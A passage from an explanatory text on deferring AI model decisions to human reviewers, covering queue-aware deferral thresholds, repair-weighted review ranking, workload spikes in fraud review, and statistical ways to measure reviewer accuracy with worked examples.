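A daily budget treats every minute of review time as equal, whatever the time of day. If cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, each new deferral also delays other cases. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay in the penalty for deferring. Their rule defers a question when the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the combined penalty for the review and the extra waiting that the deferral causes. The threshold therefore depends on the time and the length of the queue.

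Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $10, and every waiting case costs $2 per round. In each round, there is a 50% chance that the expert finishes a case. For the last case of the day, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Cases already waiting | Cost of adding one more | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12 | 88% |
| 5 | $32 | 68% |
| 10 | $52 | 48% |

Earlier in the day, the cost is usually higher, because cases that arrive later may have to wait too.

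Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. If experts got 20% of these cases wrong, every threshold in the table would fall by 20 percentage points. With five cases waiting, the system should then defer only when the model's accuracy is below 48%.

Their system starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it learns only from the cases it defers. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop deferring such answers and never collect the reviews that would show many are wrong. To prevent this, the researchers use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until they have enough reviews.

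In a test on 50,000 medical exam questions, this method and one that ignored the queue did equally well when experts finished each case before the next one arrived. When experts were slower, taking account of the queue was essential to keep costs low.

### Errors that a reviewer can fix

A reviewer may see that an answer is wrong without being able to correct it. Park and colleagues include this in their ranking for answers written by language models:

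review value = risk of being wrong × ease of repair × impact / review cost

One test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained a deliberate error such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. With a budget of 144 reviews, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. Neither could have done much better, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers.

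The risk ranking selected about 43 errors that the available evidence could fix, while the value ranking selected about 102. After repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the value ranking.

The value ranking achieved this result by selecting errors that were easy to fix. In one run, it sent reviewers 56 of the 60 changed numbers and none of the 60 answers that had overstated how widely a finding applied. When the researchers weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, the value ranking did worse than the risk ranking. Their score also gives no credit for withholding an answer that a reviewer recognises as wrong but can't fix, though in many organisations this would be almost as useful as correcting it.

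No people reviewed the answers. The researchers decided how easy each error was to repair based on its type, and whether a repair counted also depended largely on the type, so some of the advantage was built in. A real organisation would have to measure how often its reviewers fix each kind of error, which it also needs to know to calculate the gain per minute.

### Why average workload misleads

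A threshold that sends reviewers the right amount of work on average can still overwhelm them on some days. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated a system that approves low-risk transactions, blocks high-risk ones and sends the rest to analysts. The system automates a group of transactions only if recent random checks show a low enough error rate, and without that evidence it sends everything to review.

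| | Online payments | Card payments | Blockchain transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share sent to review | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Median period | 23.2% | 34.6% | 40.4% |
| 95th percentile | 32.4% | 100% | 54.8% |
| Periods above 30% | 8.8% | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| Periods above 50% | 0% | 40.8% | 10.8% |

On the card data, the system sent an average of 46.0% of transactions to analysts, but at the 95th percentile it sent all of them. The test covered 24 hours, and on average the system approved nothing automatically until almost the seventh hour, because it hadn't collected enough evidence.

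A bank with 1,000 card payments an hour might have enough analysts to review 460, the average hourly workload. If every payment in one hour goes to review, 540 are left over. At the median workload of 346 reviews an hour, the analysts can clear 114 of those each hour, so catching up would take almost five hours. Deng's simulation counts reviews but doesn't model queues or shifts, so it can't show how long customers would wait.

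The average is also a poor guide to how often a given limit will be exceeded. The blockchain data had a lower average than the card data and far fewer periods above 50%, but almost all of its periods were above 30%.

An organisation can keep the threshold fixed and hire more reviewers for busy periods, or fix the number of reviews and let the threshold move. When many cases arrive, a moving threshold requires a larger gain from each minute of review, so the cases with the smallest gain stay with the model. This is usually cheaper than hiring, but two identical cases can get different treatment on different days. It also requires the model's answers to be safe enough to use when reviewers are busy, and Deng's system lacked evidence that they were.

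### Measuring reviewers on the deferred set

The gain from deferral depends on reviewers' accuracy on the deferred cases. Ordinary records don't contain this figure, but an organisation can estimate it from random samples, cases that two people judge separately, and cases with known answers.

Comparing a random sample of all cases with a random sample of deferred ones measures the selection effect, as described for moderators. The sample of all cases also reveals the model's confident errors. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some random cases, partly for fairness, because a deferral system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst and so lower that analyst's measured accuracy.

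A sample of all cases isn't enough by itself, because it contains few deferred ones. If the system defers 5% of cases, a sample of 200 will include only about ten deferred cases.

Having two people judge each sampled case separately reduces the need for expert labels. On a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, every disagreement contains exactly one mistake, so an expert only has to check a sample of the agreements to estimate average accuracy. Suppose two reviewers judge 200 deferred cases and disagree on 50. An expert checks 50 of the 150 agreements and finds that both reviewers were wrong in five, which suggests 15 such cases in all. The reviewers made 50 mistakes in the disagreements and about 30 in the agreements, or 80 in 400 judgements, so their accuracy is about 80%.

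Without the expert, the organisation would have to assume that the two reviewers' errors were independent. Agreement on 75% of cases would then imply an accuracy of about 85%, which is too high because the reviewers sometimes made the same mistake. Five errors in 50 checks also gives only a rough estimate. With sampling error alone, the reviewers' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 85%.

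A team can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by adding cases with known answers to their queue. These should be earlier deferred cases whose outcomes later became clear, for example through a biopsy or a customer's report of fraud. Even these cases may be unrepresentative, since doctors don't biopsy every patient.

The number of deferred cases needed to estimate an accuracy *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

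*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating an accuracy of about 70% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.0025, or about 320 cases. A margin of 3 points takes about 900 cases. At six minutes each, 320 reviews take 32 hours, and estimating accuracy separately for ten reviewers would take 320 hours.

Comparing reviewers with the model can take even more cases, because both accuracies are uncertain. In group A, reviewers beat the model by 5 points. If their errors are independent of the model's, measuring that difference to within 5 points would take about 760 cases, more than the group contains. In group B, where the difference is 20 points, about 115 cases would be enough to measure it to within 10 points. Cases where deferral helps a lot are therefore the easiest to identify.

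Checks use the same reviewers whose time the organisation is trying to save. In Deng's data on online payments, analysts reviewed 27.0% of transactions in total when the system randomly checked 5% of them. Checking 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation, but checking 30% raised it to 37.6%. Deng also proves that old checks can't guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how fast it changes. Reviewers' accuracy can also change as the cases or workload change, so one careful measurement isn't enough.

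The organisation can then group the cases by the model's confidence and calculate the gain in each group. Here is an invented example with 200 cases in each:

| Model's confidence | Model right | Reviewers right | Minutes per review | Extra correct decisions per 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 60% | 4 | 1.3 |
| 60–70% | 65% | 78% | 3 | 4.3 |
| 70–80% | 75% | 86% | 2.5 | 4.4 |
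| 80–90% | 85% | 89% | 2 | 2.0 |

With 1,100 minutes, reviewers could judge all the cases where the AI's confidence is between 60% and 80%, adding 48 correct decisions. Starting from the least confident cases would add only 23 in the same time. The best cases to defer are therefore in a middle band of confidence, which a single threshold can't select.

### Cases that neither judges well

That rule leaves the model to decide its hardest cases, and it gets only 55% of them right. Ordinary review adds little on these cases, but there are other ways to handle them.

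One option is to gather more information. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) mentions further medical tests as a possible cost of declining to answer. For an ambiguous post, a moderator could read the rest of the conversation or ask the user what they meant. Suppose this raised reviewers' accuracy in group A from 55% to 85% but took ten minutes per case instead of six. Reviewers would then add 3.5 correct decisions per 100 minutes, about four times as many as with ordinary review. More information helps only if it bears on what made the case unclear, so a second copy of the same blurred scan wouldn't help.

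An expert can be good value on these cases even at a much higher wage. In group A, ordinary reviewers at $30 an hour cost $60 for each extra correct decision. An expert at $120 an hour who took the same time per case and got 80% right would cost $40. In group B, an expert with 95% accuracy would cost $16 per extra correct decision, compared with $5 for an ordinary reviewer, so experts should review group A and leave group B to others. If a case has no agreed answer, an expert can't supply one, so the organisation has to clarify its rules.

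When neither of these is practical, the organisation can default to the action that does less harm if it is wrong. If a missed fraud costs $95 and delaying an honest payment costs $5, delaying is cheaper on average whenever the chance of fraud is above 5%. The default action should be easy to reverse if possible, such as holding a payment instead of closing the account.

A safe default can work almost as well as careful review when one kind of error is far worse than the other. Alves and colleagues tested a policy of rejecting every flagged bank application. When a missed fraud was 88 times as costly as a wrong rejection, the policy's cost was 0.96 per 100 applications, compared with 0.79 for their own method. When it was only 3.5 times as costly, the figures were 23.95 and 10.2. The policy mostly harms honest applicants, since the published figures imply that about 84 of every 100 flagged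 applications were legitimate.
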